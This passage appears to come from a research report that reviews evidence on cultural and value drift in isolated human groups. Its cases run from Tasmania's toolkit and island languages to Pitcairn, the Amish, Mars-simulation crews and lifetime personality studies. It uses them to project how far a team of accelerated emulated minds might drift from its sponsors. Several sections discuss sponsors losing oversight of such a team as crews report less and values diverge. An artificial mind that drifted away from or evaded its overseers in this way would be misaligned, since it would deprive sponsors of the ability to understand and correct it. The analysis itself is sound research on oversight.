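People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, roughly 4,000 people lived there and used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes.

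In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that the Tasmanians once made a wider range of things than they did later. Archaeologists at one site found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and later none. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. Early European visitors reported that the idea of eating fish disgusted Tasmanians, so people who gave up a practice may have come to find it repellent. But one archaeologist thinks the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished.

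Henrich explains the losses with a model of imperfect copying. Suppose N people are learning to make nets, and all of them copy the best net-maker. Most will do worse than their teacher, by a typical amount α (alpha). But their results vary, by an amount β (beta), and occasionally a lucky mistake or experiment makes someone better than the teacher. That person becomes the model for the next generation. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. If their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, average skill changes in each generation by

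change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore improves only if N is above a critical size, e^(α/β − 0.577).

If a skill's α is eight times its β, the critical size is about 1,670 learners. A connected population of 4,000 learners would get better at the skill, while one of 800, Henrich's estimate of how many Tasmanians might learn a given craft, would slowly get worse. If α is only five times β, the critical size is 83, and both populations would improve. The same fall in numbers could therefore make a difficult craft decline while an easy one keeps improving. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. Random copying, as in the neutral model, does not predict that the hardest skills would disappear first.

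A hundred fast minds would be well below the critical size for difficult crafts. But they could keep written instructions and recordings, and their best performer need not die, so they would probably lose few technical skills. The model is also hard to apply to values, because learners can see whose net catches the most fish but have no comparable test of whose moral judgement is best.

### The dispute over Tasmania

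In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and Henrich's account of Tasmania. They cite studies of small societies in which people learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or where everyone copies the most common behaviour, larger populations are not more skilled.

They also argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the end against something rough. After giving up bone points, Tasmanians continued to weave baskets, build seaworthy bark canoes, and mine and trade ochre, all of which seem harder. If so, the islanders' losses don't fit the model, which predicts that people lose their most difficult skills first.

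The wider evidence was also mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two linked larger populations to more complex tools. Of the six that did not, four found a link only with the riskiness of the environment. Mark Collard, who co-wrote the critique, had also co-written a study that supported the population link. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger ones. The critique notes that larger societies have more specialists, which could explain such findings.

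Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole equation is multiplied by p. Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical size stays the same unless p is zero. They also argue that the negative studies used the wrong population size, because the model depends on how many people share information. A band of 200 that regularly meets other bands may belong to a pool of thousands.

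The reply is convincing about the mathematics, since people who never copy anyone more skilled than their parents must be rare. It does not address the bone points, because it leaves Tasmania for a separate paper. Comparisons with other places give Henrich some support. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder climate than the Tasmanians but stayed in touch with larger groups to the north, and they had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. The Tiwi, who had little contact with the Australian mainland 50 kilometres away, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples. These few comparisons cannot show that isolation was the cause, but they make it hard to attribute the Tasmanians' simple tools to the cold.

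### Laboratory tests

In a 2013 experiment that Henrich and colleagues cite in their reply, Maxime Derex and colleagues varied the size of groups while keeping everything else the same. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players watched a demonstration of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game, then practised and learned from one another. The larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

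In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied how many people each learner could observe. Each participant learned from either one or five members of the previous generation. Over ten generations of an image-editing task, performance improved steadily only among participants with five people to learn from. In a second task, the first generation was trained to tie complex knots. Later generations lost skill in both conditions, but faster when each learner had only one person to watch.

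Having more people to learn from does not always help, though. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper planes flew further over the generations when each participant saw one predecessor's design, but not when each saw two or four, possibly because participants couldn't remember so much information. Most people can also improve a paper plane by trial and error, whereas few could work out a climbing knot that way. Together, the experiments suggest that having others to learn from matters most for skills that are hard to discover alone.

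Partial isolation may be best for innovation. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, used a computer game with human players and learning programs, and found that large, partially connected populations produced the most complex innovations. Separate groups can try different approaches before they compare results. A sponsor might therefore have good scientific reasons to keep several teams of fast minds apart for a while, even though this would also give each team time to develop its own values.

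### Words in island languages

Languages leave better records than values do, and islands provide many examples with similar histories. *Rate of language evolution is affected by population size* (2015), by Lindell Bromham and colleagues, compared 20 Polynesian languages in ten pairs of close relatives. The researchers counted changes in basic words such as those for "hand" and "water". They recorded a loss when a language lacked a word that its sister and other relatives shared, and a gain when it had a word found in no related language. Languages with more speakers gained words faster, and those with fewer lost them faster.

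The pattern mostly did not appear elsewhere. Several of the same researchers repeated the test on 153 pairs of languages from three families in *Population Size and the Rate of Language Evolution* (Greenhill, Hua and colleagues, 2018). They found no effect in the 81 Austronesian pairs or the 58 Bantu pairs. Among the 14 Indo-European pairs, smaller languages did lose words faster, but in one of the two analyses this result depended on a single pair, Upper and Lower Sorbian.

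The number of speakers is only a rough guide to isolation, because a small language may have many neighbours. Padilla-Iglesias, Gjesfjeld and Vinicius (2020), in *Geographical and social isolation drive the evolution of Austronesian languages*, measured isolation more directly, as the distance to the nearest land where people of another culture lived. They used population figures from before large-scale modernisation because current ones can mislead. For example, a standard reference lists 2,000 speakers for Hawaiian, which was once among the largest languages in the region.

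In a study of 25 pairs of languages, distance had the strongest effect of the five factors tested. More isolated languages changed their basic vocabulary faster, mainly by losing words. The standardised effect on losses was about three times the effect on gains (0.86 against 0.29). Languages with larger populations gained words faster, as in Polynesia, but they also lost them slightly faster, which contradicts the earlier result.

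War with other cultures had the opposite effect to distance and slowed both gains and losses. The researchers suggest that people in conflict with outsiders have less chance to pick up their words and may guard their own language as a mark of identity. So two communities that both have little friendly contact with outsiders can change at very different speeds. If this applies to values as well, a team of fast minds that felt threatened by ordinary society might hold on to its founding beliefs more tightly than a team that simply lost touch.

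### Communities that keep old ways

Iceland is the standard example of an isolated community that changes slowly. Settlers, most of them from Norway, arrived in the late ninth century, and Icelanders today can read medieval sagas in modernised spelling without great difficulty. In 1962 the linguists Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt estimated that Icelandic had replaced about 4 per cent of its basic vocabulary per thousand years, compared with about 20 per cent for literary Norwegian. Norwegian changed under the influence of Danish and Low German, while Iceland received few immigrants and had a strong written tradition. Icelandic pronunciation changed much more than its vocabulary, so how slowly the language appears to have changed depends on which part of it is measured.

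Emigrants can preserve what their homeland loses. The Jews whom Spain expelled in 1492 took their Spanish to the Ottoman Empire, and their descendants continued to distinguish several consonants that speakers in Spain later merged. They also adopted many words from Turkish and French, but much of the difference between the two forms of Spanish comes from changes in Spain.

The Ottoman Jews' conservatism made their speech sound old-fashioned to Spaniards, whose own speech had changed. Fast minds would hardly face that kind of gap, because ordinary society would barely change during their project. A team that kept its founding values would therefore stay close to its sponsors and represent them better.

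A more extreme case is the Lykov family, who belonged to the Old Believers, a conservative branch of Russian Orthodoxy. They fled into the Siberian forest in 1936 and met no outsiders until geologists found them in 1978. By then they had lost much of their technology and cooked in birch bark because their kettles had rusted away, but they had kept almost all of their religion. They still prayed as their ancestors had and refused most of the food the geologists offered. However, the father was still alive and the children had known nobody outside the family, so these 42 years are weak evidence of what a community would believe after several generations.

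Nobody knows how common such conservatism is. Linguists and journalists seek out communities that seem to have changed little, and few people write about isolated villages that changed at an ordinary pace.

### Pitcairn and closed religious communities

Moral norms may be freer to change than tools. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites comparative research in which traits tied to the physical environment, such as technology, changed more slowly than traits tied to social structure. A badly made canoe sinks, but a community can survive with many different rules about marriage or obedience. However, the evidence on norms in isolated communities consists mainly of striking individual cases.

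In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn, an uninhabited island in the South Pacific, with six Polynesian men and about a dozen Polynesian women. By the end of 1800, violence, accident and illness had killed all the men except John Adams. He turned to the ship's Bible, and he and the surviving women raised the children as strict Christians. British officers who landed in 1814 found the community so orderly and devout that they did not arrest Adams. In 1838 the islanders adopted a legal code that gave women the vote, 55 years before New Zealand became the first self-governing country to do so. In 1886 a missionary arrived, and almost the whole island soon became Seventh-day Adventist.

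These changes were fast, and nobody could have predicted them from the values of the first settlers. They also show how much one person can matter in a tiny community. Adams shaped the first generation's religion, and a single visitor changed the island's religion a century later. But Pitcairn was completely isolated for only 18 years, until an American ship came across it in 1808, and outsiders had a part in most of what followed. A British captain, for instance, helped to draw up the 1838 code.

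In 2004, when the island had fewer than 50 inhabitants, a court convicted six of its men, including the mayor, of sexual offences against girls. Some of the crimes were decades old. Before the trials, several island women defended the men by saying that sex at a young age was a local custom. The women who testified against the men did not accept any such custom, and abusers have also gone unpunished for decades in schools and churches in large, connected societies. The case is therefore weak evidence that isolation had changed the community's moral standards. Isolation may have mattered mainly because the victims had nobody to turn to, and a lack of supervision can be mistaken for a change in values, as it can with distant officials.

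Isolated religious communities have lasted longer, though few are fully isolated. The Old Order Amish, whose ancestors came to North America from the eighteenth century onwards, still speak a German dialect, end formal schooling at about fourteen and avoid owning cars. They trade with their neighbours every day, but they remain different because each congregation regularly reviews its rules, including which new technologies to accept, and because members who break the rules risk being shunned. Roughly one child in ten or more never joins the church. Those who leave are probably the least attached to its rules, so their leaving helps to keep the church conservative.

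Even with these efforts, the Amish have changed. Many now run small businesses instead of farms, and disagreements over rules have split them into dozens of groups with different standards. Their relatives in Europe started with the same beliefs but gradually gave up their separate way of life, and the last Amish congregation there merged with a Mennonite one in 1937.

The Oneida Community in New York gave up its norms much sooner. Its members founded it in 1848 and regarded every man in the group as married to every woman. They abandoned this in 1879, after attacks from local clergy and growing demand among younger members for ordinary marriage. Two years later the community became a company. Contact with the surrounding society did bring the group back to ordinary marriage, but it took 31 years and came with the threat of prosecution.

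None of these cases can supply a rate of change. Nobody surveyed the members' beliefs at the start, the founders had unusual values before they withdrew, and people remember the communities because something remarkable happened to them. Pitcairn and Oneida do show that a small group can change its basic rules within one lifetime. The Amish show that a group can resist change for much longer, but only with constant effort.

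### Values in countries with growing contact

National surveys measure norms much better, though the countries surveyed are neither small nor isolated. Jackson and Medvedev found that national values diverged between 1981 and 2022 on 27 of 40 survey questions. The spread among countries grew most on questions about personal freedom, by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and 61 per cent for whether euthanasia is.

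Two societies' values can diverge even as both grow richer. Between about 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from similar starting points. On a 100-point scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 49 to 74 in Canada and from 29 to 44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 20 points to 30. Similarly, if a sponsor sees the values of fast minds moving in the same direction as those of ordinary society, the gap between them may still be growing.

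Countries whose citizens agreed more with one another also tended to differ more from the rest of the world. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that agreement within a team of fast minds would be poor evidence that the team still resembled humanity.

On average across all 40 questions, the standard deviation among countries rose modestly, by about 0.4 points per survey wave on the same scale, or about 2.4 points over roughly forty years. The divergence slowed over time. The surveys can't show whether the same countries would have diverged faster without contact.

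### What these rates would mean for fast minds

The table shows the best measured rates projected over 100 and 1,000 subjective years. The gap between Canada and Hong Kong has two projections, one assuming random change and one assuming steady change, both calculated as in the earlier model.

| Measured change | 100 subjective years | 1,000 subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian bone tools relative to stone tools | 5% fewer | 42% fewer |
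| Basic words replaced, Icelandic | 0.4% | 4% |
| Basic words replaced, literary Norwegian | 2% | 20% |
| Spread of values among countries, average of 40 questions, steady | 6 points wider | 60 points wider |
| Canada–Hong Kong gap on homosexuality, random | 22 points wider | 71 points wider |
| Canada–Hong Kong gap on homosexuality, steady | 50 points wider | off the scale |

On these figures, a community that lived for a thousand subjective years would still share most of its basic vocabulary with the people who sent it, but its moral views might have changed by any amount. Even the average for all 40 questions gives a standard deviation above 50, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

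The rates differ partly because those for language and tools are averages over a thousand years or more, which include many reversals, while those for values come from a few decades in which some opinions moved unusually fast. Perreault's artefacts also changed more slowly when measured over long periods. Moral opinions measured over a millennium would probably show a lower rate than the table suggests. The Canada–Hong Kong comparison also concerns one of the fastest-changing values of the period, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a typical case.

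Some of the long-run rates are unreliable too. In the family tree used for the Austronesian word counts, Jawe and Nelemwa, two New Caledonian languages with about a thousand speakers each, split practically zero years ago. Yet researchers counted 133 changes in one and 144 in the other. Dividing the changes by the years would give an absurdly high rate.

The greatest difficulty is that human communities change partly because children replace their parents. Children learn a language imperfectly, ignore some of what their elders tell them, and grow up under different conditions. Over a thousand years a human community goes through about forty generations. A team of emulations might keep the same hundred members for the whole period, or it might train a new group every few subjective decades. Historical rates could be far too high for the first kind of team and roughly right for the second.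 Evidence of how much adults change when they spend a long time with the same few companions would be more useful for predicting how far the first kind of team's values would move.

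## Experiments with isolated crews

Researchers have collected some evidence of this kind for space agencies, because astronauts on a flight to Mars would spend two or three years with the same few people. They have shut volunteers in mock spacecraft for up to 520 days and questioned them before, during and after their stay. They have also studied crews in orbit and teams that spend the winter in Antarctica.

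An isolated crew might report less to the people in charge, follow their instructions less closely, or come to care about different things. These changes are easy to confuse. For instance, a crew that has simply learned its job also has less to report.

| Study | People | Length | One-way delay for messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-105, Moscow, 2009 | 6 men | 105 days | 20 minutes in the last 35 days |
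| Mars-500, Moscow, 2010–11 | 6 men | 520 days | up to 12 minutes |
| SIRIUS-19, Moscow, 2019 | 3 women, 3 men | 120 days | 5 minutes from day 11 to day 108 |
| SIRIUS-21, Moscow, 2021–22 | 3 women, 3 men (one woman left on day 32) | 240 days | up to 5 minutes |
| HI-SEAS, Hawaii, three missions | 6 on each | 8–12 months | 20 minutes |
| International Space Station, 2013–19 | 12 men from several crews | 168–215 days | none |

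Even the longest delay in the table means a wait of only about 40 minutes for an answer. For a mind running at s = 1,000, 40 minutes pass in 2.4 seconds of calendar time, which is too short for anyone at ordinary speed to read and answer a question. At s = 5 they take eight minutes, which a sponsor could manage. These crews were therefore much better connected to the outside than most fast minds would be.

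### Crews that report less

Vadim Gushin and his colleagues at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow, which hosted the Mars and SIRIUS simulations, have spent years classifying what crews tell mission control. Gushin, Shved and colleagues (2012) report in *Crew-MC interaction during communication delay in MARS-500* that the Mars-500 crew had no telephone from day 35 to day 490 and relied mainly on recorded video for their work. The organisers also staged a sudden loss of contact in the second half of the mission.

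*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports that, over the months, the Mars-500 crew told mission control less about their needs and problems and made more decisions alone. Sometimes the controllers no longer knew enough to give useful advice. The staged loss of contact made the problem worse, because each side began to act on guesses about what the other thought, and both became less satisfied with their exchanges. The researchers call this pattern "detachment".

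The SIRIUS-19 crew also communicated less with mission control as the mission went on. The two could telephone each other without delay during the first and last ten days, and they held 320 calls in the first period and 34 in the last. The average call lasted about two minutes in both. The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to fewer than 120 a week at the end, and the crew mentioned problems and requests in them less often.

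Delay cannot explain the fall in calls, because neither period had one. A crew has many questions in its first ten days that it never needs to ask again, and Supolkina and colleagues accept that growing skill explains part of the decline. Contact also rose temporarily when the crew simulated a Moon landing, which is consistent with their mostly getting in touch when they faced something new. *The main phenomena of space crews' communication* (Supolkina, Shved and colleagues, 2023) found that cosmonauts' communication with the ground from the space station also varies with their workload and stress.

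Other evidence is less reassuring. *Interpersonal perception and communication of the ISS crew with Mission Control Center* (Gushin, Vinokhodova and colleagues, 2014) reports that in the Mars simulations, crews' relations with mission control changed at the same time as relations inside the crew got worse. *Some psychophysiological and behavioral aspects of adaptation to simulated autonomous Mission* (Gushin, Shved and colleagues, 2012) reports that when mission control gave the Mars-105 crew more freedom, some members became more active and self-governing, while others were "closing the communication channel" and reported considerably lower mood and energy. A sponsor who heard less and less from a team of fast minds could not tell from that alone whether its members were competent, unhappy or no longer interested in the sponsor's opinion.

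### Independence and loyalty

Mars-105 came close to a direct test of looser supervision. For the first 70 days, mission control set the schedule and talked to the crew in real time. For the last 35 days, the crew planned their own work, and every message took 20 minutes to arrive. The crew liked the change, met the mission's goals and suffered no adverse effects, according to *High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission*.

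Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011) interviewed the men afterwards for *Personal values and crew compatibility*, and several called the reduced contact "a relief". One trivial reason was that the telephone woke afternoon sleepers less often. The men had also resented orders given without reasons. Two of them disliked the fixed diet so much that they lost a lot of weight, and mission control's response to the crew's request for different food frustrated them. One man recalled that the Russians sometimes carried out instructions in their own way while the Europeans followed them exactly.

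These were disagreements about methods and living conditions. The men still wanted the simulation to succeed, and there is no sign that any of these crews replaced the mission's goals with their own. But this is weak evidence of loyalty, because the crews had little to gain from abandoning their tasks and many members hoped for further work with the agencies.

SIRIUS-21 had a rough control group, which is rare in this field. *A tale of three teams* (Lungeanu, DeChurch and Contractor, 2023) compared the isolated crew with two teams of students at an American university, who did the same group tasks over the same eight months without being isolated. Members of all three teams regularly named the teammates who motivated them, led them or made tasks difficult. The isolated crew named more people as motivating than the students did, and also more people as making tasks difficult. This may have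 less to do with isolation than with time spent together, since the students usually met for about an hour a week. Members of all three teams named fewer leaders as the months passed, which suggests that isolation did not cause the decline in the crew.

An injury forced one woman to leave SIRIUS-21 on day 32, and the remaining five crew members split into subgroups that lasted until the end. A separate study of these five by researchers at the University of Tsukuba found that the boundary between their work and private relationships blurred in the second half of the mission, but that their performance did not decline.

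### What happened to the crews' values

Gro Sandal, a psychologist at the University of Bergen, has measured crew members' values directly. About once a month, each person reads 21 descriptions of people and rates on a six-point scale how much each resembles them. The answers give scores for ten values, including benevolence, which is concern for the people one meets often, such as crewmates, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. A change in universalism would matter more than a change in benevolence for a team that was supposed to act for humanity.

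In Mars-105, average scores for achievement, benevolence and universalism fell. In Mars-500, scores for tradition, benevolence and stimulation fell and those for self-direction rose, according to *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015). *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues, 2019) reports questionnaire results from four Chinese volunteers confined for 180 days. Their scores for power and universalism fell, but those for benevolence rose.

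Separate analyses of the same crews also disagree. Sandal's *"Groupthink" on a mission to MARS*, an earlier account of Mars-500, reports a marked fall in how much the crew valued achievement and tradition, and that most differences in values caused less tension over time. The 2015 paper reports that differences in benevolence caused more tension over time. *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* (Sandal, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports that self-direction rose in both Mars simulations, but in the 2011 analysis the Mars-105 average fell slightly.

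One would expect inconsistent results from such small crews, since one or two men can shift the average of six. Even if no value were really changing, ten independent tests would have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual threshold for significance. Three changes in one crew, as in Mars-105, are more than luck would normally produce, but the values that changed differ from crew to crew.

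The largest of these studies followed twelve astronauts on the space station. Sandal and Smith (2026), in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, found that benevolence fell until about the middle of the mission and then recovered, while power and hedonism rose and then fell. The fitted curve for benevolence implies a dip of very roughly a third of a point on the six-point scale. Universalism remained the highest-rated value and did not change significantly. Seven to ten days after landing, the men's priorities were much as they had been before launch, except that power had become somewhat more important.

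The temporary dip may have had little to do with isolation. It came when three new people were replacing half of the station's six-person crew, and a group with new members often has to settle again who does what. Sandal and Smith also suggest that people in confinement give less weight to goals they can't pursue there, which could help them cope. If so, a fast mind's values might partly recover once it had regular contact with ordinary society again, at least after a few subjective months away. Nobody has tested this for an absence of fifty years.

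### Agreement and factions

Sandal and her colleagues also looked for groupthink, in which members of a close group avoid disagreement and stereotype outsiders. They expected the Mars-105 crew's values to become more alike. Instead, the men saw one another as increasingly different, and tension over hedonism, benevolence and tradition grew. Interviews revealed three pairs of friends, two of which were between men of different nationalities. In at least two pairs, the friends had similar values, although the researchers looked for the similarities after they knew who the friends were.

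The evidence from other crews is mixed. The Mars-500 crew came to see their values as more alike in most respects, and the SIRIUS-19 crew's styles of communication converged. At Concordia, a French and Italian station in Antarctica, a crew of about a dozen grew apart. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) followed them for ten months, using questionnaires and wearable sensors that recorded who was near whom. Loneliness and conflict increased, cohesion fell, and by the ninth month people kept more to others of their own nationality. Members also reported more conflict and suspicion when they had more close contact with others.

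Cantisani and colleagues did not measure values, and some crew members occasionally left their sensors off. Still, the study suggests that isolation can divide a group as well as unite it. Social pressure might push a whole team of fast minds in one direction, but it could instead split the team into factions that each move away from ordinary society in their own way.

### A shared accent in Antarctica

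Isolated people soon develop customs of their own. The HI-SEAS crews lived in a small dome on a Hawaiian volcano, where support staff left supplies quietly at odd hours to avoid meeting them. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* describes how the crews organised shared meals, films, dancing and board games. Pronunciation is easier to measure than such customs.

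Harrington, Gubian and colleagues recorded 11 of the 26 people who spent the winter of 2018 at a British Antarctic station (*Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter*, 2019). Each read the same 28 words aloud before leaving for Antarctica, when they hardly knew one another, and four more times between March and August. The researchers measured a resonance of the voice that rises as the tongue moves forward.

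As a group, the speakers began to pronounce the vowel in words like "flow" and "code" further forward in the mouth. They also became more alike in three of the four vowels tested, because those who had started furthest from the average moved most. Some of this convergence could be a statistical effect, since a person whose first recording was unusual would probably sound more typical the next time. But that would not explain why the whole group moved in one direction on the vowel in "flow".

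The researchers then built a computer model with 11 simulated speakers, each based on one person's first recordings. In each of 5,000 exchanges, one speaker produced a word and another added the sound to its memory if it was close enough to the expected vowel. The model predicted the direction of the real changes more often than chance, although it exaggerated the size of some. The model did not include friendship, status or a wish to belong, so imitation alone may be enough to start a new accent.

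The changes were small, and two people, an American and a native German speaker, strongly influenced the results. The German speaker may only have been improving her English. The participants also knew what the study was about. Still, the study measured a few adults beginning to develop a shared convention within a year. At s = 1,000, the roughly five months between the first and last Antarctic recordings would take less than four hours.

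A change in an isolated crew's accent is weak evidence that its values have changed, because people can start pronouncing a vowel differently without noticing, but they usually know when they have changed their minds about something important. Accelerated minds might therefore sound strange to their sponsors long before disagreeing with them.

### What 520 days can reveal

The members of these crews were unusual from the start because agencies chose them for their health, skills and calm temperament. *Examining personal values in extreme environment contexts* compared participants in Mars simulations with mountaineers, soldiers and people who spent the winter in Antarctica, and found that all four groups gave high priority to self-direction, stimulation, universalism and benevolence. A team of researchers who volunteered for emulation might be just as carefully selected, but people with different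 priorities could react differently to isolation.

The crews also knew roughly when they would go home, and in a simulation anyone could leave. Their families, employers and friends would still be there, which gave them a reason to remain people who could fit back into their old lives. Sandal and Smith add that astronauts may hide tension for fear of harming their careers. *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution* describes longer postings, the 26-month tours of ten Danish military personnel in Greenland, but these men served on a staggered rotation, so new colleagues kept arriving.

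The most serious limitation is how short these experiments are. The 520 days of Mars-500 correspond to about twelve and a half calendar hours at s = 1,000. The random drift in the earlier model would typically move a mind 1.2 points out of 100 in 520 days, or 0.06 points on Sandal's six-point scale. Her questionnaire has two questions for most values, so a person's raw score usually changes in steps of half a point. The crew could have been drifting at that rate without anyone noticing, though the drift would become large over a thousand subjective years. To detect it at human speed, researchers would have to follow many more people for many more years.

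## How much one person's values change over a lifetime and beyond

The longest of the crew experiments lasted 520 days. Psychologists have followed people in ordinary life for much longer, in one case for 63 years. A mind at s = 1,000 would live through that span in 23 calendar days. Unlike the histories of islands and languages, these studies follow the same individuals.

Most of the long studies measured personality traits, which are habits of thought, feeling and behaviour, rather than values. Researchers usually group traits into the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and openness to new experience. Traits and values overlap, since someone who becomes more conscientious will probably care more about duty. But a person could also change religion while keeping the same temperament.

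### Relative position and average level

Suppose a thousand people fill in the same questionnaire about caution twice, thirty years apart. Researchers can compare the average scores to see whether people in general have become more cautious. They can also check whether the people who were most cautious the first time still are, compared with everyone else. Psychologists call this consistency rank-order stability and measure it with the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between the two sets of scores. At a correlation of 1 everyone has kept their relative position, and at 0 the first score doesn't help predict the second. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who started above average has a 67 per cent chance of still being above average when the correlation is 0.5, and a 60 per cent chance when it is 0.3.

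The correlation and the average can give opposite impressions. If every member of a team of fast minds came to care ten points less about ordinary people, the correlation would still be 1. In terms of the earlier model, a falling correlation mostly reflects random movement (σ), in which people change in different ways, and a change in the average reflects steady drift (μ).

Correlations also fall short of 1 because people answer carelessly or have a bad day. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to separate such errors from real change by asking the same questions three times. Real change builds up from round to round, but errors don't. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, applies this method to American adults who answered the same survey three times, about ten years apart. For neuroticism, the correlation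 was 0.78 between the first two rounds and 0.80 between the last two. If only real change had lowered these correlations, the twenty-year correlation would have been 0.78 × 0.80, or 0.62, but it was 0.72. If the difference is due to error, as the method assumes, the true twenty-year correlation is 0.83, which is equivalent to about 0.99 from one year to the next.

Other estimates are lower. James Conley, who pioneered this kind of analysis in 1984, put the figure for personality at 98 per cent a year. According to *Beyond stability* (1992), his estimates ranged from 99.5 per cent for intelligence to 93 per cent for self-opinion, which is mainly satisfaction with life. In a comment on Schimmack's post, Conley suggested that the newer estimate was too high because people had answered identical questions each time. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) calculates 96 per cent from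 much older studies.

Small differences between these percentages have large effects over time. If 99 per cent of the correlation remains each year, half of it is gone after 69 years. At 98 per cent it takes 34 years, and at 93 per cent less than ten. Nobody has estimated the figure for values over a comparable period, so it could lie almost anywhere in this range.

### From school to old age

People's personality traits become more consistent as they grow up. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and estimated the correlation between trait scores measured 6.7 years apart. The correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn, Schwaba and colleagues, 2022) combined 189 samples with 178,503 people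 and found that stability levels off earlier, in young adulthood.

It is less clear whether stability falls again in old age. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) examines the disagreement. If stability does fall, and failing health is the reason, the decline would not apply to an emulation.

Average personality traits also change with age. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) combined 92 samples and found that people become more self-assured, conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between 20 and 40. In old age they tend to become less sociable and less open to new experience. Bleidorn and colleagues found slightly smaller changes overall, but a larger and more consistent rise in emotional stability.

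The changes in the 2006 analysis were about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation per decade. Even at the lower rate, they would add up to 25 standard deviations over a thousand subjective years, which is impossible, so this maturing must slow down or stop. Much of the maturing probably comes from starting work, forming a household and raising children, and an emulation scanned in middle age would already have done most of these things.

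Two studies have followed people from adolescence to old age, with different results. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared personality questionnaires that 1,795 Americans filled in at high school in 1960 and again fifty years later. Across ten traits, the average correlation between the earlier and later scores was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. The average trait shifted by 0.63 standard deviations, mostly towards greater maturity. On a typical trait, about 40 per cent of people changed by more than measurement error could easily explain, and 98 per cent did so on at least one of the ten.

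*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) found almost no stability over 63 years. Teachers had rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics, such as perseverance and steadiness of mood. Of these children, 174 rated themselves at age 77 and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the positive correlations with the teachers' ratings was statistically significant, and the highest was 0.12.

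Damian and colleagues point out that this study used a single question per characteristic and different judges at the two ages, which is a serious weakness. Even at 77, people's self-ratings correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings by people who knew them well, so a teacher's opinion from 1950 could hardly have predicted either set of ratings well. When Harris and colleagues allowed for differences between raters in a more complex model, the estimate rose to 0.26 for steadiness of mood and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though only the first was statistically significant.

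Both studies began in adolescence, when people change quickly, so they probably exaggerate how much an adult volunteer would change over the same period. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier study of 99 men tested in middle age and again thirty years later. Correlations between the two tests ranged from 0.28 to 0.74, depending on the trait.

### Values and attitudes in adults

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised the list of ten basic values that Sandal used with isolated crews. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) tracked the same values for twelve years in 1,599 people aged 16 to 84 from a large Dutch household panel. They found clear differences between generations. Millennials, for example, gave more weight to pleasure. In VU Amsterdam's account of the research, Leijen says that Millennials also changed their values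 faster than older people, while some core values stayed surprisingly stable.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (2024) used a larger sample from the same panel, 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70 over eleven years. It found few differences between people born at different times, but individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood. A team of fast minds that kept the same members might change little if values differ mainly by generation, but its values would keep changing if each person's do, unless the cause is something an emulation would not experience, such as retirement or the death of parents.

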